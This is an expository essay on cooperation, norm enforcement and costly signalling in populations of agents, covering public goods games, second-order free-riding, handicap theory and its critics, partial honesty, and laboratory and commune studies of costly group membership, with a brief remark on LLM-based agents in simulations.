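# Costly signals, norm enforcement and cooperation in populations of agents, and what the models imply for groups of AI systems

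## Cooperation, norms and signals in populations of agents

Groups of people, animals and computer programs often depend on their members doing things that require some sacrifice and mostly benefit others. Many groups encourage this with norms, which are patterns of behaviour that members usually follow and that others often punish them for breaking, such as queuing or paying one's share of a bill. Biologists, economists, political scientists and computer scientists model populations to find out when self-interested agents come to follow norms and when the norms collapse. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices and does better or worse as a result.

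In many of these models, agents can also signal that they are good partners, that they belong to the group, or that they will punish violators. Sending a signal sometimes lowers the sender's payoff. The central question is whether this loss helps the group cooperate and, if so, how.

### A game for four players

Economists usually study the problem with a public goods game, in which each player earns more by keeping its money, but the group earns most if everyone contributes. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) used a standard version. Four players get 20 tokens each and decide, at the same time, how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the players, regardless of how much each contributed. So each token contributed returns only 0.4 of a token to the player who gave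 it, and 0.4 to each of the other three.

If all four players contribute everything, the pool grows from 80 tokens to 128 and each receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If only one player contributes nothing, that player keeps 20 and receives 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the others get only 24. Whatever the others do, contributing everything leaves a player with 12 fewer tokens than contributing nothing. If all the players see this and act on it, nobody contributes and each ends up with 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this outcome, where the good is never produced and there is nothing to free-ride on, from one where some people contribute and others benefit without contributing.

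The game can be extended with sanctions, which are penalties that one agent or an institution imposes on another for breaking a norm. After seeing the contributions, each player may spend tokens to reduce another player's earnings, and each token spent removes three. The table shows the results for some cases with one free-rider.

| What the three contributors do | Free-rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not |
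| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 |
| All three spend 2 tokens | 26 | 22 | – |
| Two spend 2 tokens, one spends nothing | 32 | 22 | 24 |

When all three contributors punish, a free-rider earns 26 instead of the 32 he would have earned by contributing, so the threat deters him. But each contributor would rather keep the 2 tokens and let the other two punish. If one of them does, the free-rider earns 32, the same as if he had contributed, and the threat no longer deters him.

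This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from the order that others create by punishing, without helping to punish. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) describes the sanctioning system as itself a public good. The obvious fix, a metanorm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators, only moves the problem up a level, because someone must also bear the burden of the extra punishing.

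Real people punish more than this reasoning suggests they should. Pfattheicher and Keller reshuffled the groups in each of six rounds so that nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not profit from the target's better behaviour later. Three quarters of their 182 participants, all young men in Germany, still paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. But the sums were small. Over the six rounds, participants spent on average about 7 tokens each on punishment, compared with 78 on contributions, and a token was worth five euro cents.

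Many evolutionary models assume that the people who punish are the same people who cooperate. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) tested this assumption in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. They identified free-riders, who would contribute nothing however much others gave, and matchers, who would match others' contributions, and then had both play a single round. Free-riders spent an average of 1.38 on punishing low contributors and matchers spent 1.14, a difference well within what chance would produce. The comparison of how many people punished at all (57 per cent against 44) rests on only 46 participants, so it could easily miss a moderate gap. Still, the study gives no support to models in which only cooperators punish.

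### What counts as a norm

The definition of a norm given above comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) uses it in its simulations. The definition suits modellers because it refers only to things they can count, namely how often agents do something and how often others punish them when they don't. It also treats a norm as a matter of degree.

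Philosophers tend to think definitions of this sort leave too much out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) argues that regular behaviour is not enough to make a norm, since nearly everyone cleans their teeth in the morning but would do so whatever they expected of others. Axelrod's definition avoids this problem because it also requires punishment, and nobody is punished for not brushing. The Ik are a harder case for it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described them as a starving people who hunted alone and in secret so that they would not have to share. Hardly anyone shared, yet the sharing norm explains the secrecy. People hid because they expected that they would otherwise have to share, and a count of acts and punishments would miss that expectation. This makes little difference for the simple agents in most models, which have no expectations beyond their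 strategies. It matters more for people, and perhaps for AI systems that can reason about what others will think.

Some shared patterns of behaviour don't need sanctions. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) separates conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, from norms that settle a conflict between individual and group, such as taking one's litter home. A driver has no reason to keep right in a country that keeps left, but a picnicker does have a reason to leave litter behind, so the litter norm needs enforcement. Groups also enforce some "silly rules", where one person's compliance gives nobody else a direct material benefit.

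### Signals and three kinds of cost

A signal is an act or mark that affects others through what they infer from it or how they have come to respond to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts signals with cues. An injured deer's limp helps a wolf pick its prey, but it is only a cue because it does not benefit the deer and did not arise to inform wolves.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, characterised cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Such messages can be believable when the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that must assign a new employee, Sally, to either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job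 and 1 from the other. The firm also wants her in the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can take her word. If a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the firm could learn nothing from her claim.

A promise to contribute to the public pool resembles the altered example. If other players contribute only when they expect others to contribute, a free-rider who makes the promise gains as much as anyone from being believed.

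Would it help to make the promise expensive? Before answering, it is worth separating three payments that discussions of "costly cooperation" often run together:

- The cost of complying is what an agent gives up by following the norm. In the game above it is 12 tokens: 20 paid in, less the 8 that come back.
- The enforcement cost is what the punisher pays to impose a sanction, which was 2 tokens for each punisher in the table.
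- The signalling cost is what the sender gives up to send a signal, as distinct from the other two. The game has none so far.

A rough way to distinguish these costs is to ask what each would achieve if nobody saw it. An unseen contribution still adds to the pool and an anonymous fine still makes its target poorer, but an expensive badge that nobody sees achieves nothing. One act can combine the costs, since a person who bears the cost of punishing a free-rider may also impress onlookers, so a modeller has to specify which cost is meant. Sigmund and colleagues assign separate costs to contributing and punishing, and leave out signalling. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles include signals in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, and treat the minimum cost of signalling separately from second-order free-riding.

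To see what a signalling cost might do, we can let players buy a badge that declares they will contribute. The price goes to nobody, and contributors refuse to play with anyone who lacks a badge. A player without one keeps 20 tokens. A contributor gains 12 tokens by joining a group of contributors (32 instead of 20), but a free-rider gains 24 (44 instead of 20). So as the price rises, contributors stop buying the badge before free-riders do, and no single price keeps free-riders out while letting contributors in.

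A cost difference would work, meaning that the signal costs more to send when it is false than when it is true. If the badge cost contributors less than 12 tokens and free-riders more than 24, only contributors would buy it. This would be an honest-signalling equilibrium, a stable state in which only agents of the advertised type signal and others rightly believe them.

Expelling free-riders can produce the same result. Suppose the group plays ten rounds and expels a free-rider after the first. Membership is now worth 120 tokens to a contributor but still only 24 to a free-rider, so if a badge costs everyone 50 tokens, only contributors gain by buying it. The price separates the two only because the group remembers who free-rode and expels them. A signal might also help without sorting anyone, for instance by letting willing punishers know that there are enough of them to act together. It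 is not obvious that such a signal needs to cost anything. The claim that costly signals sustain cooperation can therefore mean several things, and different models support different ones.

### How strategies spread and when they last

In most of these models, agents follow fixed strategies rather than reasoning their way to the best choice, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the standard rule for this change, the replicator dynamics. In its step-by-step form, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff.

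Under this rule, contributors become rarer in the public goods game without punishment. When random groups of four are drawn from a large population in which 90 per cent contribute, contributors earn 29.6 on average, free-riders 41.6, and the population as a whole 30.8. The contributors' share in the next generation is therefore 0.9 × 29.6 / 30.8, or about 86.5 per cent. After six generations fewer than half contribute, and the share keeps falling.

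The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the same dynamics arise without genes if each agent looks at one randomly chosen other and, when that agent earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. But agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, so under the pure replicator rule a population made up entirely of contributors would stay that way for ever. Modellers usually add a little random mutation or experimentation to avoid this.

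A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread. For games between two players the biologist John Maynard Smith gave an exact condition. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff to strategy X against strategy Y. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M,

- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

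The second line covers newcomers who, while rare, do exactly as well as the residents. S is then stable only if it does better against the newcomers than they do against each other. Otherwise the number of newcomers can drift upwards by chance.

The same reasoning shows a weakness of punishment in the four-player game. Universal free-riding is stable, since a lone contributor would earn 8 where everyone else earns 20 or more. A large population of contributors who all punish also keeps out a rare free-rider, who gets 26 while nearly everyone else gets 32. But a newcomer who contributes and never punishes earns 32 like the rest as long as there is nobody to punish, and so do others like her, so neither line of the condition holds for the punishers. Sigmund and colleagues point out that such agents can multiply unnoticed until free-riders can enter with impunity.

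### Four kinds of model

Equations like the replicator dynamics give the clearest results, because one can often prove which states are stable and exactly how the answer depends on each payoff. They usually assume that everyone in a very large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, and this assumption can change the answer. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed agents on a grid and had them play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game, with their neighbours. When the payoff was 2.8 for exploiting a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defection took over, as the equations predict. When the payoff for exploitation was only 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a repeating cycle, although defecting was still the better reply in every encounter.

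Nowak and May's grid is a simple agent-based model, a computer simulation that follows many individual agents with their own rules of behaviour and records what the population does. Such models can include neighbourhoods, memory and differences between agents that would make the equations unsolvable, but their builders often do not fully understand why they get the results they get. When Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's simulations of norm enforcement, for example, his most hopeful result, which came from five runs of 100 generations, usually reversed in runs of up to a million generations. A simulation can show that a result is possible under stated rules, but showing that it generally happens requires many long runs over a wide range of settings, preferably with some mathematics as well.

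In reinforcement learning, an agent develops a strategy by trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned rewards, without inheriting a strategy or needing to copy one. Researchers can place several such learners in a simulated world where "contributing" or "punishing" is a long series of movements that each agent has to discover. This can show whether agents are able to learn a norm from experience, which is simply assumed in the equations. But all the agents are learning at once, so the behaviour each one must adapt to keeps changing, and the outcome may depend on the learning algorithm or on how the researchers set the rewards. A failure to cooperate may only mean that the agents did not train for long enough.

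Some simulations use agents built on large language models, which have already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about promises, fairness and revenge. The researcher describes the game in words and records what the agents do and say to each other. These records are direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, which equations cannot provide, but weak evidence of what behaviour would survive selection, because most such studies include no selection. A model may also recognise a famous game and play it as the textbooks recommend, so a change of wording or a newer version of the model can produce different behaviour even when the payoffs are the same.

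## When the cost of a signal keeps it honest

No single price made the badge in the public goods game work, because free-riders gained more from wearing it than contributors did. Economists and biologists have worked out more generally when a signal escapes this problem. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some agents have a quality that matters to others but that others cannot see, such as strength or skill.
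2. Agents without the quality would gain if others believed they had it.
3. Others treat an agent better when it sends the signal.
4. To an agent with the quality, the better treatment is worth more than the signal costs.
5. To an agent without it, the better treatment is worth less than the signal costs.

If all five premises hold, the result is an honest-signalling equilibrium. Premises 4 and 5 each compare an agent's cost with what that agent stands to gain, so neither requires the signal to be costly for agents who tell the truth. Premise 3 is a stronger assumption than it looks, because agents have no reason to send a signal that nobody watches for, or to watch for one that nobody sends. A group can therefore stay without signals even where an honest one would work.

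### From job markets to peacocks

The economist Michael Spence used this reasoning in the early 1970s to explain why employers pay more for educated workers. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) summarises his model. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is. Education takes less able applicants more time, money and effort, so the extra salary can justify a certain amount of education for able applicants but not for the rest. Employers can then rely on the diploma even if the course taught nothing useful. Spence wrote that a signal could not tell applicants apart "unless the costs of signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability".

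In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train impresses peahens because it is a burden, and a male who survives in spite of it must be strong. He called such traits handicaps, and later argued that their wastefulness makes them reliable. Early mathematical models counted against the idea, because a choosy female's offspring inherit the burden along with the father's quality. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic males should evolve with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added a second version, in which males adjust their display to their condition and a display of a given size burdens a better male less. Penn and Számadó regard this as a separate and sound hypothesis, but most biologists treated the two versions as one "handicap principle".

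Alan Grafen formalised the idea in 1990. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) restates his example. A male has quality q, a number between 0 and 1, and displays at level a. He survives with probability q^a, and his fitness is this probability times his success with females. Each extra unit of display multiplies his chance of survival by q, which halves it for a male with q = 0.5 but cuts it by only 30 per cent for one with q = 0.7. The better male displays more, and females can judge his quality from the display. Grafen concluded that "only costs enforce honesty" and that Zahavi had been right, and most of the field agreed.

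### Generosity as a signal of quality

These models concern mates and employees. In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) use the same logic to explain why anyone would provide a public good. They consider a group of n members, where n is between 10 and 100. A share p of the members are high quality and the rest are low quality, and each member knows only their own type.

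Each member can give every other member a benefit g, for example by sharing a large catch. Giving costs a high-quality member c and a low-quality member c'. Each member then chooses one ally. A high-quality ally is worth more than a low-quality one, and keeping track of who gave costs the chooser a little. A member earns s each time someone chooses them, and several members can choose the same ally. The game is played once, so nobody can return a favour later, and without the alliances nobody would give anything.

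Now suppose that high-quality members give, low-quality members don't, and everyone picks an ally at random from the givers. There are n choosers and only pn givers, so each giver ends up with 1/p alliances on average and earns s/p. In a group of reasonable size, a low-quality member who gave would earn about the same. Honesty therefore holds when

c' > s/p > c.

Giving must leave high-quality members better off and low-quality members worse off. With s = 3, c = 5 and c' = 15, this is true when p is between 0.2 (3/15) and 0.6 (3/5). The table shows one case below this range, one inside it and one above it.

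| Share of high-quality members (p) | Earned from alliances (s/p) | High-quality member's net gain from giving | Low-quality member's net gain from giving | Who deviates from honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 30 | 25 | 15 | Low-quality members, who start to give |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | Nobody |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1 | −11 | High-quality members, who stop giving |

When high-quality members are rare, each giver attracts so many allies that faking is worth a cost of 15. Each giver attracts fewer allies as high-quality members become more common, until the benefit of giving no longer covers its cost.

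If both costs rise by 10, to 15 and 25, honesty requires p to be between 0.12 and 0.2. The group with p = 0.4, which signalled honestly before, now stops signalling because 7.5 does not cover a cost of 15. Raising the cost for everyone can therefore deter honest members as well as fakers.

Lowering c alone has the opposite effect. If giving costs high-quality members nothing, the upper limit disappears and honesty holds at any p above 0.2. Gintis and colleagues point out that c can even be negative, so that high-quality members would gain from giving even if nobody were watching. In their model, then, honest senders need not bear any cost. The other members are deterred because giving would cost them c', which is more than the alliances they would win are worth to them.

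*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent-based model of a similar case. Bacteria on a grid can release a substance that helps their neighbours only if enough of them release it. Cooperators give off a detectable trace of it as a by-product, at no extra cost, and some cooperate fully only once they detect enough of the trace. A liar, which gives off the trace without cooperating, has to make it specially. Even when making it cost only 0.01, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for cooperating, lying was almost never advantageous. Free-riders that sent no signal were harder to eliminate and often survived alongside the cooperators, because nothing excluded them from the benefit.

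Signals can also be honest when senders face the same cost but differ in what they gain. Gintis and colleagues show that this is possible if an alliance is worth more to high-quality members than to low-quality ones. Expelling free-riders from the public goods game worked in the same way, because it made membership worth more to contributors.

*Cooperating to show that you care* applies similar reasoning to trustworthiness, with a gift as the signal. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A sender who is indifferent to the receiver gains 4 by winning her trust and betraying it. A sender who values her payoff as much as his own would repay her trust and also gain 4, counting 2 for himself and 2 on her behalf. Both would burn up to 4 to win her trust, so burning money can't separate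 them. But if the sender gives the money to the receiver instead, a gift of 5 deters only the indifferent sender, because the caring one values her gain as much as his loss. Deterring senders who care slightly, but not enough to repay trust, takes a larger gift.

### Punishing as the signal, and how signalling starts

Gintis and colleagues suggest that punishing free-riders could be the generous act. Suppose that imposing a penalty large enough to deter free-riders costs a strong member 5 and a weak member 15. The numbers in the table then apply unchanged. With p = 0.4, strong members punish because it brings them alliances worth 7.5, and weak members leave the punishing to them. Strong members are no longer tempted by second-order free-riding, because they would lose their allies if they left the punishing to others.

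This is only a sketch, and the punisher in it signals strength, not commitment to the norm. Later models deal with signals of willingness to punish. More generally, the condition for honesty does not include the benefit g, so an honest signal can be useless or harmful to the group, as when a strong man shows his strength by bullying his neighbours.

The paper gives several reasons why helpful signals might prevail. Someone who is generous to the group may also be generous to an ally, and a group whose members signal by helping may outcompete other groups. Helping may also attract a larger audience. Among the Meriam of the Torres Strait islands, young men build reputations as hunters by providing turtles for feasts, and 54 of these feasts drew an average of about 175 people. Gintis and colleagues concede that punishing someone may not attract as large an audience, and they describe the role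 of costly signals in enforcement as untested.

Even where honest signalling would be stable, it has to get started. When c is above zero, the model has two stable states, one with honest signalling and one with none. In a group without signals, a lone giver bears the cost c and attracts no extra allies, while a lone watcher bears the cost of looking for givers who aren't there. But the barrier can be low. Putting n = 20 and p = 0.4 into the model's equations, with the same costs as before, shows that both habits begin to spread if two of the 20 members adopt the honest strategy and two watch for signals, as long as the cost of watching is less than about a third of the difference in value between a good ally and a poor one. Chance alone could produce a change this small. A return to no signalling is much less likely, because most members would have to drop the habit at once.

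If c is negative, signalling can start easily, because high-quality members give whether or not anyone responds, and others then learn to respond. Kinship can make c negative, since a gene for giving also benefits from what relatives receive. If an act costs 5 and gives 1 to each of 20 others, c is negative once average relatedness in the group exceeds a quarter. Signalling that began among relatives can then continue among strangers, provided p stays in the right range. If quality is inherited, p may leave that range, because high-quality members do better and become more common, which raises p. The model therefore has to include some process that keeps producing low-quality members, such as high-quality parents sometimes having low-quality offspring.

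### Whether honest senders have to pay

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) directly challenged the handicap principle. Its simplest example is a signal that is harmless to senders who claim no more than their true quality and lethal to those who claim more, so everyone signals honestly and no one bears the cost. A deposit that only liars forfeit works similarly.

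A lethal penalty is unrealistic, so they also proved the result for costs that change smoothly. For honesty to be stable, a slight exaggeration must cost a sender at least as much as the sender gains from it. This condition determines how steeply the cost rises at the sender's true quality, but the cost can stay close to zero up to that point. They constructed a cost function for Grafen's own mating game under which the cost to honest males is less than 0.01.

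Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended this to a very wide class of games. A sender of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource and would gain B(z) from getting it. The receiver wants to give a sender of that quality exactly ẑ. What must the signal add to or take from the sender's payoff so that asking for ẑ is also best for the sender? When gains and costs simply add up, the answer is

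T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels the sender's incentive to ask for slightly more than ẑ. When ε is above zero, the third term makes the sender worse off for any small departure from ẑ. D(q) is the net effect on an honest sender, and it appears in neither of the other terms, so it can be a cost, zero or a benefit without changing whether small lies benefit the sender. When fitness is survival multiplied by reproduction, as in Grafen's model, the terms are not fully independent, but honest signals can still cost nothing or even benefit the sender.

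Számadó and colleagues trace Grafen's finding that honest signals must be costly to two extra assumptions. He assumed that cost always rises with the strength of the signal, and that the lowest-quality males do not signal and bear no cost. Together these assumptions imply that every other male must bear some cost. They may well be true of some animals, but they concern particular signals and do not follow from the requirement of honesty.

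Defenders of costly signalling answer that the theory is about the cost of faking, so a signal that costs honest senders nothing is no counterexample. Grafen himself co-wrote *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014), which presents the theory this way. Penn and Számadó reply that this is Zahavi's second hypothesis under the name of his first, and that the shared name has led biologists to measure the wrong thing. Measuring how much energy honest animals spend on their displays cannot show what keeps the displays honest. In any case, the measured costs are often small. Nestlings' begging calls are less costly than the theory led people to expect, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones.

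The critics are right that, mathematically, honesty does not require waste. They now prefer to speak of "trade-offs" that differ between senders, arguing that a cost means little until it is compared with the benefit. That is fair, but the inequality in Gintis and colleagues' model already compares the two, so the new term changes less than the tone of the dispute suggests.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* also provides some experimental evidence, from a signalling game with human players. The experiment separately varied the cost of honest signals and whether the trade-off differed between types of sender. According to Számadó and colleagues, people signalled honestly whenever the trade-off differed, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable. Because Számadó worked on this experiment too, a replication by someone on the other side of the argument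 would be welcome.

An honest signal can have a low cost only if that cost stays low for the truth and rises sharply for a lie. This condition often doesn't hold in nature, so the proofs do not show that real signals will have low costs. If a nestling's calls attract predators, they do so whether or not it is hungry. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, note that the classic prediction of a single necessary cost for honest begging holds only when the cost is independent of the nestling's condition.

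Lachmann and colleagues expect cost-free signals where the signaller and receiver share interests or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before she mates, so the cost of growing the train has to deter males from exaggerating their quality. A male sparrow's black bib takes almost no resources to grow but indicates how well he fights. Other sparrows can test him by picking a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability.

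Penalties from receivers have another advantage, which is that a liar can't control how harshly others retaliate. Senders will always look for easier ways to produce a costly signal, and this gradually undermines it. But a sparrow that misreads an honest bib starts a pointless fight. Somebody also has to do the attacking, so in a larger group the burden of enforcement and the temptation to leave it to others return.

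### Signals that are only partly honest

So far each signal has been either fully honest or useless. But in a 1997 result by Carl Bergstrom and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine (2013), the cost of keeping a signal honest was so high that both senders and receivers would have been better off if the signal had never evolved. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) proposed an alternative in which some senders lie and receivers believe the signal only some of the time.

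An example shows how this can be stable. Suppose a quarter of senders are high-quality. A sender gains 10 if a receiver accepts him. Signaling costs a high-quality sender 1 and a low-quality sender 3. A receiver gains 5 from accepting a high-quality sender and loses 5 from accepting a low-quality one. If receivers believed every signal, every low-quality sender would gain 7 by faking, and receivers would then lose on average by believing the signal. So a cost of 3 is far too low for full honesty.

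If all the high-quality senders and a third of the low-quality ones signal, half of all signals are true, and receivers break even by accepting them. If receivers accept three signals in ten, the average benefit of faking is 3, equal to its cost. If fakers become more common, receivers lose by accepting signals, so they accept fewer and faking is no longer worthwhile. The opposite happens if fakers become rarer.

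The signal still carries information in this state. It raises the chance that a sender is of high quality from 25 to 50 per cent, and a sender who stays silent is never of high quality. High-quality senders earn 2 each, while receivers do no better than if they rejected everyone. The cost difference still matters, because high-quality senders have a reason to signal every time only if signalling costs them less than it costs the fakers. But the faker's cost no longer has to exceed the whole prize.

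The same reasoning makes the limits in Gintis and colleagues' model less strict. They assume that all members follow one rule, which excludes mixtures of this kind. If members decide separately, then at p = 0.1 low-quality members start giving until a fifth of the group gives. Giving then earns 3/0.2 = 15, which equals its cost to a low-quality member, so no more of them start. Half the givers are of high quality, so choosing among them is still much better than choosing from the group at random. At p = 0.75 high-quality members drop out until 60 per cent of the group gives, and everyone who still gives is of high quality. Signals separate the two types completely only when p is between 0.2 and 0.6, but they can be useful well outside that range.

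Partial honesty may also evolve more easily than full honesty. In simulations by Bergstrom and his co-authors, populations could reach partial honesty, whereas earlier work had often shown only that full honesty would last once established. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, studied Spence's education model under the replicator dynamics and found that complete separation of able and less able applicants was unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures played an important part. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* had concluded in 1993 that perfect honesty would almost never occur. People also seem to manage partial honesty. For *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) ran laboratory games in which the signal cost too little to align the two sides' interests, and found that signals could still convey some information.

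## Costly practices as marks of group membership

Many groups make demands of their members that have no obvious use, such as wearing odd clothing, avoiding ordinary foods or undergoing painful initiations. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) argued that rational people might still benefit from joining such groups. He treated a religion as a club whose members produce something together and get more out of it when the others take part wholeheartedly. Seemingly useless demands can reduce free-riding in such a club. Iannaccone also applied the argument to communes and other groups outside religion.

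The demands might work by selection, keeping out people who would not contribute, or by changing the people who join. A man whose clothes make him unwelcome in the town's bars has less to do outside the group, so he may give it more of his time. Members may also come to find the practice less of a burden. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* proposes a psychological explanation of how people bear the short-term burdens of ritual. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, describe the anthropologist Richard Sosis's related idea that committed members learn through their upbringing to discount these burdens. If a practice works only by selection, imposing it on people who can't choose their group achieves nothing.

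### Choosing a group that wastes money

*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested the argument in a laboratory, without any religion or group identity. Players in groups of four each had ten tokens to keep or put into a pool, which paid 0.4 per token, as in Pfattheicher and Keller's game. In the "sacrifice" version, players could ask for a group in which each kept token was worth between 0.55 and 0.95 instead of the usual 1, and the lost value went to nobody. The experimenters grouped players with similar requests and set the value of a kept token to the average of the group's requests. A kept token was always worth more than 0.4, so players in every group still earned the most by keeping everything.

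This waste costs free-riders more than contributors. If kept tokens are worth 0.6, a free-rider who keeps all ten loses 4, while someone who contributes all ten loses nothing. The design sorted people well. Free-riders made up 9.1 per cent of the groups with a sacrifice and 40.6 per cent of the rest. None of the 12 people who had free-ridden in an earlier ordinary game asked for a sacrifice. A few free-riders did join groups with a sacrifice, but this would have benefited them only about half the time.

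Aimone and colleagues assigned another 40 people to groups at random, to separate selection from changes in behavior. The table shows average contributions, out of ten tokens, in the two rounds with sacrifices.

| Value of a kept token | Chose group, first round | Assigned, first round | Chose group, second round | Assigned, second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 to 0.65 (0.60 if assigned) | 7.00 | 4.06 | 7.25 | 4.38 |
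| 0.70 to 0.90 (0.75 if assigned) | 3.59 | 2.67 | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 1.83 |

In the first round, the sacrifice did not raise contributions among people who had not chosen it. In the second round it may have, but each figure for assigned players rests on only 12 to 16 people. Whether people had chosen the sacrifice made a much bigger difference to contributions. Some of that difference may come from people changing their behaviour, since many contribute more when they expect others to, and players in a high-sacrifice group knew that the others had asked for something similar.

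Members of the sacrifice groups also earned slightly more on average, though the trend was weak in the first round. This was possible because people who contributed a lot had little left to waste.

### When everyone burns the same amount

Lang and colleagues used a harsher waste that fell on contributors and free-riders alike. They first asked 372 students in the Czech Republic how much they would contribute to a common pool for each amount that others might give. From the answers, they classed 171 as cooperators, 94 as selfish, and 107 as "tempted", meaning they cooperated until free-riding became profitable enough. Each student then chose between two groups for five rounds of a public goods game, with 40 crowns per round and a pool that doubled. Both groups expected members to contribute as much as possible, but one required every member to first give up part of the 40 crowns to show that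 they intended to do so. The experimenters randomly set the waste at 15 per cent for half the students and 2.5 per cent for the others.

A week later, 284 of the students played. The first row of the table is a count, and the other rows are estimates from the study's statistical models. The earnings are converted from the published coefficients.

| | 15%: wasteful group | 15%: other group | 2.5%: wasteful group | 2.5%: other group |
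| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who chose it | 90 | 99 | 122 | 61 |
| Chance of contributing nothing in a round | 6% | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| Chance of contributing everything left | 34% | 13% | 26% | 8% |
| Earnings over five rounds (crowns) | 286 | 287 | 313 | 284 |

Students who burned 15 per cent contributed much more of what they had left, but the amount they burned cancelled the whole gain. Those who burned 2.5 per cent earned the most, about a tenth more than the students who had declined to.

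The more expensive signal seems to have separated cooperators from selfish players better. When the signal cost 15 per cent, 57 per cent of cooperators and 32 per cent of selfish players chose it. When it cost 2.5 per cent, 67 per cent of cooperators and 61 per cent of selfish players did. The sample was too small to be sure that the difference between the two prices was real. The higher price also had a drawback, since over two fifths of cooperators did not choose the signal.

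It is a little odd that the signal sorted players at all, because selfish players had at least as much financial reason to pay as cooperators did, as with the badge that cost everyone the same. Players' expectations of each other may explain the result. In a pilot study, people who chose the wasteful group were more likely to expect the full return that comes when everyone cooperates. In the main experiment, among players offered the expensive signal, 30 per cent of the selfish ones complained of waste when explaining their choice, compared with 14 per cent of cooperators. If selfish people stay away because they expect little from others, the signal could stop working once they learn how well its senders treat each other.

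The experiment also had no group whose members declared their intentions for free. Burning a single crown per round was associated with large contributions, but it is hard to say whether burning the crown mattered or whether the declaration alone would have been enough.

### What happened to real communes

Communes are a good place to look for the same effect outside the laboratory because they depend on shared work and many fail. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. The more demanding communes tended to last longer, as the theory predicts. In an older count of 143 communes founded in the United States between 1776 and 1900, 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones.

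But these communes set their own rules, so a link between costly rules and survival may not be causal. A commune whose members are already devoted can demand more of them, and one that lasts for decades has more time to accumulate rules. Religion may also help communes last in ways unrelated to costly signals. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge pointed out that members who expect their reward in the next life are less likely to leave when this life disappoints them. A shared doctrine can also settle who is in charge.

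*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) examined the survival of 454 modern communes. Between 1995 and 2000, 14 per cent of the religious communes and 22 per cent of the others disbanded. Once the study controlled for other differences between the communes, religion no longer had a significant effect. Neither did joining fees, compulsory income sharing or a rural location, all of which might discourage free-riders. Older communes, larger ones and those that owned their land were more likely to survive.

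I don't think this counts much against Iannaccone's argument. Missing data left only 233 communes in the main analysis. Its best estimate was that a joining fee doubled the odds of survival, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Joining fees and shared income also go to the commune, whereas his argument concerns demands that benefit nobody directly. The study does show how easily a simple comparison of religious and secular communes can mislead.

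### How a mark of membership can arise by chance

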